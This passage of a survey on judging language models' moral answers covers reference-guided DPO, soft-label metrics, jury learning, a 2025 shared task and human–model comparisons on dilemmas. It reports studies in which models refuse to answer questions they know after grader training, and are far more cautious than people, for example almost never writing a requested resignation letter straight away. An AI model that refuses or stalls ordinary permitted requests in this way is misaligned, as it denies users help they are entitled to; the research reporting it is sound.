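Here *w* is the winning answer and *l* the losing one, *p* is the model's current probability of giving an answer, and *p*₀ is its probability of giving that answer before this stage. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to its starting point. The loss falls as the winning answer becomes more likely relative to the losing one.

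The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on two tests in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4.

| Stage of training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0 | 27.1 |
| After imitating the references | 53.9 | 42.2 |
| After DPO, judging without references | 67.5 | 53.8 |
| After DPO, judging with references | 73.1 | 58.7 |

Using references in the second stage added about five points on each test. A Qwen model gained 4.9 points on one test and 2.3 on the other. References from a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, still helped.

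Shi and colleagues did not test moral questions or one-sided references, so what follows is an inference. Suppose the reference answer to the childcare dilemma is "go home". In the first stage, the model learns to give that advice. In the second, it might write two answers that recommend going home, two that recommend staying and one that sets out both sides. Under its prompt, the judge should prefer answers close to the reference and discourage content that goes beyond it. A "go home" answer would probably win, and the balanced answer could lose because it mentions considerations missing from the reference. Over thousands of similar requests, the model would come to favour keeping promises. Its score on a benchmark with the same kind of references would rise, and its developers might mistake this for moral improvement.

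The best evidence on how far such a lean would spread beyond the training questions comes from factual questions. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with a grader's verdict as the reward. Verdicts on single answers had almost no effect on how the models handled new questions, but verdicts on a whole *kind* of question had a large effect. The 750 training questions included twelve about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that the model answered correctly. When the grader accepted all twelve answers, the trained model refused to answer 5% of new questions of this kind whose answers it had known, compared with 90% when the grader rejected all twelve and nothing else changed.

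The model could still name the capitals it had refused to give. In a similar run with a strict AI judge, it got 94% of the refused ones right after the researchers blocked the words "I don't know". A lean in moral references could plausibly spread in the same way, because a model can recognise a kind of question such as "promise against career". But refusing to name a capital is simpler than weighing values, and no study here has shown that one-sided moral references produce the same effect.

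Developers might not notice such a loss. In Yue and Vance's experiments, overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal it, and a majority vote of five judges caused the same loss because the judges all had the same doubt. A developer who trains on moral references would need to test each kind of dilemma separately, with answers from both sides.

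## Scoring a model against the full range of human answers

In distributional evaluation, a benchmark's makers can store the share of annotators who gave each answer, which researchers call a soft label, and score a model by how closely its spread of answers matches those shares. For the childcare dilemma, they would record the shares for "go home" and "stay" instead of choosing one as the correct answer. A model loses marks if it almost always gives the same answer to a question that divided the annotators.

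Matching the spread is only one way for a model to respond to disagreement. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three:

- *Overton pluralism* means presenting the range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. A reply to the parent would set out the case for going home, for staying and for renegotiating.
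- *Steerable pluralism* means answering faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies. If the parent asked for advice that puts promises first, the model would say "go home" and argue from that priority.
- *Distributional pluralism* means giving each answer as often as a chosen population gives it. If 60% of people say "go home", the model says so 60% of the time.

A model can do one of these well and another badly. A reply that sets out every option covers the reasonable views but gives no verdict to compare with a 60/40 split. Steering can also push a model too far in the right direction. Suppose 70% of nurses would say "go home", and a model gives that answer half the time by default but 99% of the time when told to answer as a nurse. The instruction leaves the model 29 points from the nurses' opinion instead of 20. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani,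 2026) therefore proposes measuring how much closer steering brings a model to real people's answers, rather than just whether its answers change.

### From shares to a score

Let *q*(*y*) be the share of people who gave answer *y*, and *p*(*y*) the probability that the model gives it. Two common measures add up the following quantities over all possible answers:

cross-entropy = −Σ *q*(*y*) × ln *p*(*y*)

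Manhattan distance = Σ |*p*(*y*) − *q*(*y*)|

Lower scores are better for both cross-entropy and Manhattan distance. Cross-entropy is measured in nats when it uses natural logarithms. Manhattan distance ranges from 0, a perfect match, to 2, and researchers average it over the items to score a whole dataset, as in *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026).

In the earlier example, 60% of people call the statement about staying late at work wrong and 40% call it not wrong. Three models call it wrong with probability 99%, 60% and 50%. The first model's cross-entropy is −(0.6 × ln 0.99 + 0.4 × ln 0.01), or about 1.85, almost all of it from the second term. Its Manhattan distance is 0.39 + 0.39 = 0.78.

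| Model's split | Matches the majority label? | Cross-entropy with the soft label | Manhattan distance | Cross-entropy with the majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99/1 | Yes | 1.85 | 0.78 | 0.01 |
| 60/40 | Yes | 0.67 | 0 | 0.51 |
| 50/50 | Tie | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.69 |

Majority-label grading gives the first two models the same grade, although one reproduces public opinion exactly and the other gives almost no weight to the answer chosen by two people in five. The last column uses the conventional formula, which *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) presents alongside the soft one. This formula treats "wrong" as the only answer, so the 99/1 model gets an almost perfect score. Training on majority labels with this formula rewards overconfidence on divided questions.

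The two soft measures give different results for the 50/50 model. Its cross-entropy is only 0.02 above the best possible value, while its Manhattan distance is about a quarter of the 99/1 model's. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than Manhattan distance does, and it becomes infinite if a model gives no probability to an answer that somebody chose. The best possible cross-entropy also depends on the question. A perfect model scores 0.67 on a 60/40 question but 0.20 on a 95/5 one, so a benchmark with more contested questions makes every model look worse.

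An average score can also mislead because it depends on how many of the questions are contested. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) points out that a model predicting close to 50/50 everywhere does well on contested items because the votes are close to even. On a benchmark of 60/40 questions, such a model would score 0.20 (lower is better), while one that always predicted 99/1 for the majority's side would score 0.78. If 700 of 1,000 questions split people 95/5 instead, the 50/50 model would do worse, scoring 0.69 against 0.29. The paper therefore also tests whether a model ranks contested items as more contested than clear ones, which a model that always predicts 50/50 cannot do.

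The distance can also be small when the model leaves out a view entirely. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, people split 70/20/10 on a question and a model splits 70/30/0. The Manhattan distance is only 0.2, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chose.

Sorensen and colleagues used a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, to test how training a raw language model to be a helpful assistant affects how closely its answers to international survey questions match the public's. For American respondents, this training raised the distance from 0.37 to 0.53 for one version of Meta's Llama 2, and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma. For comparison, the distance between Japanese and American respondents was 0.26. These models are now old, but the result shows that a model can lose much of its spread of answers during training meant to align it with people.

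### Predicting each person's answer

A perfect match with the population can hide serious errors. Suppose half of a population is strict about promises and half is lenient, and 80% of the strict half and 20% of the lenient half call the parent's choice wrong. A model that swapped these two figures would still predict a 50/50 split overall and get a Manhattan distance of 0, but its distance within each group would be 1.2. Wu and Bodhwani use the same numbers to show why researchers need to check subgroups as well as the total.

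Perspectivist evaluation avoids this problem by scoring how well a model predicts the answers of particular people or groups. Xu and Jurgens (2026) describe two main designs in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of such methods. In one, a shared model reads the text, and a separate final layer for each annotator predicts that person's label. In the other, the model learns a list of numbers for each annotator from that person's past answers and combines it with a similar list for the text. The second design works better when there are thousands of annotators who each labelled only a few items.

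Jury learning uses the second design and lets the user decide whose judgments count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, tested it on 107,620 social media comments. Five people had rated each one for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 4, out of a pool of 17,280 annotators. It works as follows:

1. The user fills the seats of a jury, usually twelve, by specifying characteristics such as gender, race or political affiliation.
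2. The model predicts how every annotator in the dataset would rate a new comment.
3. The program draws 100 random juries that fit the specification, averages the predicted ratings within each, and takes the median of those averages as the verdict.

The predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that makes one prediction per comment. A version given only the groups each annotator belonged to was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from information about individuals. Among the racial groups tested, the error fell most for Black annotators, from 1.12 to 0.65.

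Eighteen moderators of online communities then composed juries for an imaginary platform, and the researchers could analyse 16 of the juries. These changed about 14% of the ordinary classifier's decisions about whether a comment was toxic. Annotators had disagreed more about the comments whose verdict changed (46% of pairs of ratings conflicted, against 37% for the others). Some of the changes may have come from a difference in accuracy between the two systems rather than the choice of jurors, because jury learning was better at predicting the average rating of ten annotators even with an unaltered panel. Comparing the same system with two different juries would isolate the effect of the choice.

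A benchmark could also use a jury, with each juror scoring an answer separately and a stated formula combining the scores. Sorensen and colleagues call this a jury-pluralistic benchmark. Suppose three jurors give "go home" 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and each gives "call the other parent and renegotiate" 0.6. "Go home" wins if the formula takes the average, 0.67 to 0.6, but renegotiating wins if it takes the lowest score, 0.6 to 0.2. The benchmark's makers still have to decide how much weight to give the least satisfied juror, but the formula makes their decision explicit.

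### The 2025 shared task

The broadest public comparison of these methods is a competition called Learning With Disagreements. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report on its third edition, to which 15 teams submitted predictions. It used four datasets:

- a sarcasm dataset of about 7,000 English exchanges, which 872 annotators rated from 1 to 6;
- an irony dataset of about 18,800 posts and replies in nine languages, which 506 annotators labelled ironic or not;
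- a paraphrase dataset of 500 pairs of questions, whose similarity four annotators rated from −5 to 5;
- an inference dataset of 500 pairs of sentences, for which four annotators judged whether the first sentence supports the second, contradicts it or does neither.

Teams could predict the spread of answers to each item, each annotator's answer, or both. The organisers had used cross-entropy in earlier editions but dropped it, citing research that found it behaves counterintuitively. They scored predicted spreads by Manhattan distance when the labels were categories. For ratings, they used Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart ratings are on the scale, so predicting a 5 instead of a 6 is penalised less than predicting a 1. For individual annotators, they used the error rate for categories and the average distance between predicted and actual ratings, as a share of the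 scale, for ratings.

The table shows the three best teams overall and two simple baselines, one that always predicts the most frequent answer or spread in the training data and one that guesses at random. Lower scores are better throughout.

| Prediction and dataset | Opt-ICL | DeMeVa | twinhter | Most frequent | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread, sarcasm | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.835 | 1.170 | 1.543 |
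| Spread, irony | 0.422 | 0.469 | 0.447 | 0.518 | 0.687 |
| Spread, paraphrase | 1.200 | 1.120 | 0.983 | 3.231 | 3.350 |
| Spread, inference | 0.449 | 0.382 | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.676 |
| Individuals, sarcasm | 0.156 | 0.172 | 0.228 | 0.239 | 0.352 |
| Individuals, irony | 0.289 | 0.300 | 0.319 | 0.316 | 0.499 |
| Individuals, paraphrase | 0.119 | 0.134 | 0.080 | 0.362 | 0.367 |
| Individuals, inference | 0.270 | 0.228 | 0.124 | 0.345 | 0.497 |

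Opt-ICL, the winner of both tasks, first trained a large language model on more than 40 other datasets whose annotators often disagreed, then on each competition dataset. To predict an annotator's answer, it put as many of that person's earlier answers as possible into the prompt. These examples made a large difference, while age, gender and other demographic details added almost nothing. DeMeVa also relied on prompts with past answers. The third team, twinhter, trained a much smaller model on pairs of texts and annotators, and did best on the two datasets with only four annotators.

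How well prediction worked depended heavily on the data. On the inference dataset, twinhter got 12.4% of individual labels wrong, compared with 34.5% for the most frequent answer. That dataset had only four annotators, each of whom had labelled hundreds of items and written explanations, and all three leading teams used those explanations. On the irony dataset, which had 506 annotators, even the winner got 28.9% wrong, only 2.7 points better than the baseline. A moral benchmark with many annotators would be more like the irony dataset. None of the four datasets is about morality. Every annotator in the test had also appeared in training, so the results don't show how well the methods would predict the answers of someone new.

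All three leading teams worked out the spread of answers from their predictions for individuals, but that method can fail. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to find the arguments on which annotators disagree. Four annotators had labeled arguments on political and religious topics with the human values behind them, such as achievement or caring. The researchers measured success by F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that were really disputed with the share of disputed cases that the model flagged. Predicting each annotator's labels and looking for differences gave an F1 of at most 0.36, worse than the 0.51 of random guessing. A model trained to predict disagreement directly reached 0.80, though it had an advantage because the researchers could balance its training data. Still, a single wrong prediction about one annotator can create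 a false disagreement or hide a real one, so a benchmark that depends on identifying contested questions should test that ability separately.

### People with unusual views

Such methods are supposed to include people who disagree with the majority, so they fail those people if they mainly predict the ones who agree with it. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 English-language datasets, two of them drawn from Social Chemistry, which was also used to train Delphi. For each annotator, they calculated how often other people answered the same items differently. They then compared this rate with the algorithms' squared error on that annotator's answers, divided by the squared range of the scale.

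The squared error rose by 0.025 for each standard deviation of extra disagreement, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.033. On a scale from 0 to 4, that is an increase of 0.4 in the squared error. The number of answers an annotator had given made no significant difference, so collecting more answers from dissenters may not be enough to remove the extra error.

The finding is a correlation, and it doesn't separate dissent from carelessness. Someone who clicks at random will often disagree with others and also be impossible to predict. This matters because research that Xu and Jurgens cite found that annotators in four language tasks gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time. A follow-up could ask the same people the same questions twice and look only at dissenters who gave the same answer both times. Until then, a perspectivist benchmark should report its error for dissenters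 separately, because an average over all annotators will mostly reflect the majority.

*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) also lists telling dissent from carelessness as an unsolved problem. Researchers used to treat an annotator's agreement with others as a sign of good work, but that doesn't help anyone who wants to keep minority opinions. Fleisig and her co-authors suggest checking whether each annotator gives consistent answers, and adding a few control questions on which nobody could reasonably disagree.

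They also report that most perspectivist research still scored models against majority labels, partly because a model usually gives one answer and researchers had no other way to judge it. The 2025 competition dropped majority labels completely, but it scored how well models predicted people's opinions, not the quality of the models' answers. The list also includes less technical problems. Collecting more opinions from minority groups takes up their members' time and risks their privacy, possibly for little benefit to them. Researchers also rarely state which disagreements they consider acceptable.

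### When the popular answer is wrong

Suppose 60% of a country's people think a landlord may refuse to rent to Roma families. A model that endorsed the refusal 60% of the time would match public opinion exactly, while a model that always condemned it would have a Manhattan distance of 1.2 from public opinion. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a model that matches the distribution of human opinions reproduces harmful ones in proportion to their popularity.

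They suggest limiting the target to reasonable answers. On a yes-or-no question, excluding one answer leaves only the other, so the item has a gold label again. That seems right for the landlord case but would be wrong for the childcare dilemma. As with Lazar's standard of reasonableness, somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable. Fleisig and colleagues argue for making that decision openly, because people can't easily contest a boundary that emerged from a vote count.

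Another reply is to claim less, as Delphi's makers did when they called their work descriptive. Wu and Bodhwani likewise separate learning what people believe from deciding how to act on it. The score then measures the model's knowledge of public opinion, not the quality of its moral advice. That knowledge is useful to a pollster or a policymaker.

### Choosing the population

A soft label has to come from some group of people, so a different mix of people gives a different target. If the strict and lenient camps described above are equal in size, 50% of the population calls the parent's choice wrong. If the strict camp makes up 70%, the figure rises to 62% without anyone changing their mind. For a chatbot with users all over the world, there is no obvious population to choose.

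The best reply is that majority labels depend on the same choice without showing it. Fleisig and colleagues describe options ranging from "democratic" panels that count everyone equally to "expert-driven" ones. They suggest that all members of a community should have a say in its norms, while a medical task needs people with medical knowledge. Many moral questions fall between the two. On assisted dying, for example, doctors know more about the drugs, while patients know more about living with the illness.

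If a dataset's makers publish each annotator's answers instead of only the totals, others can recalculate the target for a different population. Jury learning builds in this option, but a user could also choose jurors to get a desired result. Gordon and colleagues warn that a model with racist jurors will be racist, and recommend that organisations publish the make-up of their juries.

### Noisy targets

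Small panels distort soft labels as well as majority labels. If five people answer a question that splits the population 60/40, a model that predicts the true split will have an average Manhattan distance of 0.33 from the panel's shares, and the 50/50 model will average 0.40. The gap between them is 0.07, compared with 0.20 when both are scored against the population's shares. The irony dataset in the 2025 competition had about five annotators per item, so part of the winner's distance of 0.42 probably comes from the small panels and not from its mistakes.

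With small panels, Manhattan distance can even favor the wrong model. When 90% of the population gives one answer, all five annotators on a panel will agree 59% of the time. A model that predicts 100/0 then has an average distance of 0.20 from the panel's answers, which is better than the 0.24 of a model that correctly predicts 90/10. The metric therefore favors models that leave out small minorities, whose answers soft labels are meant to represent.

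Cross-entropy avoids this flaw because, averaged over many panels, it is lowest for the model that predicts the population's true split, however small the panels are. The same is true of the soft Brier score, which sums squared rather than absolute differences. The competition's organisers had reasons for abandoning cross-entropy, but a moral benchmark with five annotators per question should report one of these two measures alongside Manhattan distance.

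More annotators also help, though slowly. With 100 people, the margin of error on a 60/40 split is still about 10 percentage points either way. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting this uncertainty, especially when it is larger than the difference between two models.

### Each user sees one answer

A model can get a perfect distributional score on a question that splits people 60/40 by answering at random in those proportions. It would tell 60 of every 100 parents to go home and 40 to stay, whatever their circumstances. Two parents in identical situations would get opposite advice 48% of the time. The model would also agree with people less often than one that always gave the majority answer (52% of the time, compared with 60%).

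Sorensen and colleagues accept that randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control, and they recommend distributional pluralism mainly for tasks such as simulating a survey. The objection is weak for those tasks because the user sees the whole spread of answers.

A tester can also ask the model to state the percentages instead of sampling its verdicts. This removes the randomness of sampling but measures something else. Wu and Bodhwani warn that stated percentages, sampled answers and a model's internal probabilities are different quantities. A model might correctly state that people split 60/40 and still tell every parent to go home.

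The other two kinds of pluralism suit advice better. A single reply can set out several reasonable views, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train even a small model to write such replies. Or the model can ask what matters most to the parent and answer accordingly. Fleisig and colleagues warn that adapting to each user can also confirm misinformation the user already believes. If a parent wrongly thought a two-year-old could safely stay alone for an evening, the model would need to correct that belief, whatever the parent's priorities.

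## Comparisons of human and model judgments on divisive dilemmas

Several research teams have given the same dilemmas to people and to models, and some have sorted the results by how much the people agreed. These comparisons can show where models' judgments differ from people's and in which direction, but not whose judgments are right.

### Strong preferences without a clear answer

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023), an influential early study, gave models hard dilemmas without polling people on them. Its dataset, MoralChoice, contains short scenarios with two possible actions each. In 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, one action is clearly better. GPT-4 drafted these, and three annotators removed the ambiguous ones by majority vote. In the 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, both actions have serious drawbacks.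 The researchers wrote 100 of these by hand and used an older OpenAI model to generate more. Annotators labelled which moral rules each action broke, but not which action they would choose, so "high ambiguity" reflects the researchers' own judgment.

The team tested 28 models. They presented each ambiguous scenario in three phrasings, with the options in two orders, and sampled ten answers to each version. Most models chose the better action in the easy scenarios and had no clear preference in the ambiguous ones. A few of the smallest models were uncertain about the easy scenarios too, so evenly split answers can also mean that a model has not understood the question.

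Seven models, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, had clear preferences in the ambiguous scenarios, with an average split of roughly 80/20. GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 also tended to prefer the same actions. All four strongly preferred to refuse when a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks for help to die. Scherrer and colleagues suspected that training on human preference data had caused this agreement, but they did not test this.

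Newer models have firmer preferences. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 302 of the ambiguous scenarios. In each scenario, exactly one of the two actions breaks a moral rule. Nineteen models usually avoided that action, and for most developers, newer models avoided it more consistently than older ones.

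Sauter and Schirmer also varied the details of their scenarios. In one scenario, the only way to save a group of hostages is to kill the leader of the gang holding them. In different versions, they added that killing him would prevent further deaths, described the hostages' screams, or made the hostages the narrator's own family. Changes like these typically made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. For most models, the added benefits had the largest effect. In a survey of 132 people on 20 scenarios, the family version had the largest effect (12 points) and the added benefits had the smallest (8 points). A model can therefore agree with people about one version of a dilemma and disagree about another. The survey is too small to support firm conclusions about individual scenarios, since only about 33 people would have seen each version.

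### Where people divide and models do not

In a larger comparison, *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) put ten choices about how an AI system should behave to 1,649 American adults and 23 models. Each choice sets two of five values (safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity) against each other. In one, a user with little savings and no other job wants help writing a resignation letter after a bad day. In the "helpful" option, the AI goes through the user's finances first, and in the "autonomy" option, it simply writes the letter.

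People and models answered each question twice, with the options in reverse order the second time, and the researchers counted only answers that stayed the same. They also gave the models 20 paraphrases of each scenario. The table shows how often people and models chose the option that most people preferred. The last column covers only the newest model from each of six families.

| Option most people preferred | People | All 23 models | Newest six |
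|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy over equity (a satirical sketch) | 74.4% | 30.2% | 21.6% |
| Honesty over helpfulness | 71.6% | 87.1% | 79.8% |
| Helpfulness over autonomy (the resignation letter) | 64.1% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| Honesty over autonomy (replacing chemotherapy) | 61.8% | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Safety over equity | 57.5% | 38.6% | 51.0% |
| Safety over helpfulness | 57.3% | 91.9% | 92.0% |
| Honesty over equity | 56.5% | 14.7% | 27.1% |
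| Autonomy over safety (a drone) | 54.8% | 14.2% | 19.4% |
| Honesty over safety | 53.2% | 48.3% | 28.6% |
| Helpfulness over equity | 52.2% | 65.0% | 60.5% |

On four of the ten choices, the 23 models clearly favoured the option that most people rejected. On several others, they sided with the majority but were far more one-sided than people were. For example, more than a third of people would write the resignation letter straight away, but the models almost never would. Grading against the majority label would count that as nearly perfect agreement.

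Each pair of values appears in only one scenario, so the results don't show that models rank honesty above autonomy in general. Participants were also choosing what an AI system should do, and someone who wants a friend to write the letter at once might want a chatbot to be more cautious.

A high correlation between model and human ratings can hide this kind of exaggeration, because correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, not whether they match. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports on research in which 940 people rated 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. Predictions from two OpenAI models correlated highly with the average ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

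### Sorting real dilemmas by consensus

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) used real disputes and many more human answers per dilemma. The researchers collected 22,451 posts published on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole" between July and December 2024, and their direct replies. In one post, a parent of two asks whether it is acceptable not to pay for a brother's graduate school. Each reply contains a verdict and usually a reason. The researchers kept only replies with one of the two main verdicts, that the poster was or was not in the wrong, which made up 98.6% of all replies.

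Models train on large amounts of Reddit text and may have memorised its verdicts. The team therefore had GPT-4o mini retell each story without the forum's typical language, then asked the same model three times whether the retelling still looked like a forum post. The team kept only the 7.2% of stories that the model never identified as one. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, or 32 per dilemma.

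Ten models then judged each dilemma as many times as people had, giving a verdict and a reason each time. The measure of disagreement was:

gap = |share of people who call the behaviour acceptable − share of the model's answers that do|

The table shows the average gap in percentage points, from an earlier version of the paper by Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2025). With two possible verdicts, the gap is half the Manhattan distance described in the previous section. The "council" pools the answers of different models.

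| System | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Council of models | 22 |
| OpenAI o1 | 23 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 24 |
| GPT-4o mini | 25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus | 29 |
| Llama 3 70B and Qwen 1.5 72B | 31 |
| Mistral Large | 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 33 |
| DBRX Instruct | 34 |

Telling a model to answer as a Reddit user of a particular age and gender did not help, and the average gap was 29 points.

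Russo and colleagues also sorted the dilemmas into five nearly equal groups by the size of the human majority, from 50–60% to 90–100%. The models matched people well where consensus was highest, but where it was lowest, the gap between model and human judgments rose to about 34 points for the OpenAI models and 30 for the council. Even the best models often gave the same verdict nearly every time in the lowest-consensus group.

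These numbers can be compared with two simple baselines. Suppose the majority in each group averages 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95%. A system that split its answers 50/50 on every dilemma would have gaps of 5, 15, 25, 35 and 45 points, for an average of 25. A system that always gave the majority's verdict would have the same gaps in reverse order and the same average. On this assumption, the best single models do hardly better overall than either baseline, and on the most divisive dilemmas they all have much larger gaps than the 50/50 system.

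The decline at low consensus is also partly built into the measure, since any system with fixed verdicts will do worse as people become more divided. The decline still reflects a real difference between models and people, but it doesn't show that models reason worse about hard dilemmas, because a thoughtful adviser with settled views would have large gaps too.

The human judgments come from Reddit users who chose to comment on a particular post, in an English-speaking forum that probably reflects mainly Western norms. As with the Reddit votes in ETHICS, their verdicts are not independent. Even if the commenters were a random sample, the margin of error for an even split among 32 answers would be about 17 percentage points either way, so some dilemmas are probably in the wrong group.

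### Fewer values, and an attempt to add more

To compare reasons, the researchers used a language model to extract the values mentioned in every explanation, then grouped the results into 60 values with the help of five annotators. People and models shared nine of their ten most common values. But the top ten made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and only 35.2% of people's; they would make up 17% if all 60 values were mentioned equally often. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

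Part of this difference may come from comparing many people with a few models. One person commenting on 32 posts would probably also return to a few favourite values. The models' concentration on a few values still matters for users, because millions of them may get advice from the same model.

Russo and colleagues tried to reduce both gaps with a prompting method they call Dynamic Moral Profiling:

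1. *Count the values.* Work out how often people mention each of the 60 values, overall and for each topic, such as family or work. The estimate for a topic starts from the overall shares and can depart from them moderately.
2. *Draw profiles.* For each human judgment on a dilemma, draw a few values at random according to the topic's shares, with a weight for each.
3. *Ask the model.* Put one profile into each prompt and ask for a verdict and a reason based on it.

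With the profiles, the average gap fell from the council's 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on the most divisive dilemmas, although the profiles do not reveal how people voted. The top ten values' share of mentions fell from 81.6% to 51.3%. Profiles built from six broad "moral foundations", a well-known scheme in psychology, brought no improvement.

More random answers could explain the gain on divisive dilemmas, but not the average gap of 8 points, since constant 50/50 answers would give an average gap of 25. The 5-point figure is puzzling, however, because with 32 independent answers per dilemma, even a model with exactly the right probabilities would show an average gap of about 7 points by chance on a nearly even split. The value counts also came from comments on the same dilemmas. The result on 300 new dilemmas, where the method reduced the gap from 24 points to 11, is a better guide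 to what it can do.

A user normally sees one reply, so the team also made a version that merges several profiles into a single explanation. One hundred people compared these merged explanations with ordinary ones. They rated the merged explanations clearly more pluralistic but preferred them only 51.6% of the time.

### The same verdict on different grounds

A model may reach the same verdicts as people for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) used 500 items from the ETHICS dataset, 100 from each of its five sections. Three annotators from a pool of five judged each item, as did three leading commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) and four smaller open ones.

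For the commonsense, deontology and justice items, annotators and models also chose their reasons from fixed lists. If they thought an everyday act was wrong, they picked one or more of ten principles, such as avoiding harm or keeping promises. For the deontology items, which ask whether an excuse is reasonable, they said whether the duty was impossible to fulfil, the excuse was irrelevant, or the case was morally right or morally wrong. They could then add principles from the same list.

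The commercial models matched the majority verdict on 88% to 89% of all items, and the open models on 79% to 86%. Agreement on reasons was much lower. In the table, overlap is the number of principles that both parties chose divided by the number that either chose, so 1 means identical choices.

| Reasons compared | Two annotators | Two commercial models | An annotator and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
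| Principles, commonsense items (overlap) | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Principles, excuses (overlap) | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| Status of the excuse (agreement) | 63.2% | 76.7% | 53.7% |
| Reason in justice items (agreement) | 72.7% | 76.0% | 64.8% |

On excuses, the seven models matched the majority verdict 85% of the time on average, and would have matched individual annotators slightly less often. But a model and an annotator gave the excuse the same status only 54% of the time, so in at least roughly a quarter of the comparisons, they must have reached the same verdict on different grounds.

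But two annotators also often reached the same verdict for different reasons. They agreed on 88% of verdicts across the whole set, but on the status of an excuse only 63% of the time. The low overlap between people and models is therefore mostly not specific to models.

The models' consistent lean toward "morally wrong" is better evidence that they differ from the annotators. Annotators most often labeled an excuse "irrelevant" (37.9%), while the commercial models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. In one item, someone says they don't have to pay a toll because they stole the car. Every annotator and model rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models called the case morally wrong.

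The answer key records only which of two answers someone gave, so a verdict match doesn't show whether the reasons also match. Differences in reasoning can appear when the case changes. If the driver had borrowed the car with permission, someone who thought ownership irrelevant would still reject the excuse, while someone who had objected only to the theft might accept it. In the childcare dilemma, one adviser might say "go home" because of the promise and another because the children will be upset. If the partner then released the parent from the promise, only the first adviser would have a reason to change the advice.

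This may matter for that dilemma in particular. Annotators chose the principle of keeping promises most often for the deontology items, at 26.9% of mentions. The models chose it much less often and relied more on harm, respect and justice.

Five annotators with a broadly Central European background are a very small sample of moral opinion, and another five might have chosen reasons in different proportions. The reason a model selects from a list also doesn't show what caused its verdict. Because ETHICS consists mostly of clear-cut cases, the study doesn't show how far reasons diverge on contested questions.

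### When readers prefer the model's advice

If majorities are a doubtful standard, a benchmark could use an expert's answer as its reference instead. Dillion, Mondal and co-authors (2025) compared such answers with a model's in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. They took 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and had GPT-4o advise on each.

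According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people in the United States rated the advice without being told that some of it came from an AI. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, but the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. In a related study, 501 people preferred explanations by the older GPT-3.5 to those of other participants, though the differences were small.

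A grader using Appiah's columns as references would therefore deduct marks from GPT-4o for departing from advice that readers liked less than its own. Readers may prefer another answer to an expert's, even when the expert is a distinguished philosopher.

GPT-4o was not necessarily right where it differed from Appiah. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a casual reader may have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah thought about at length. GPT-4o also used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which may have helped it. The Wharton researcher Christian Terwiesch adds that a persuasive adviser can convince people that its advice is good. When his team had students, ethics experts and people recruited online judge advice from Appiah and the earlier GPT-4, it found no significant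 difference between the two.

Averaging the ratings can also favor evasive replies on contested questions. Suppose the strict and lenient camps from earlier are equal in size and rate advice from 1 to 7. Both give 5 to a reply that offers the parent sympathy and avoids the choice. A reply that recommends going home gets 7 from the strict camp and 2 from the lenient one. The evasive reply has a higher average, 5 to 4.5, although neither camp gave it the top rating.

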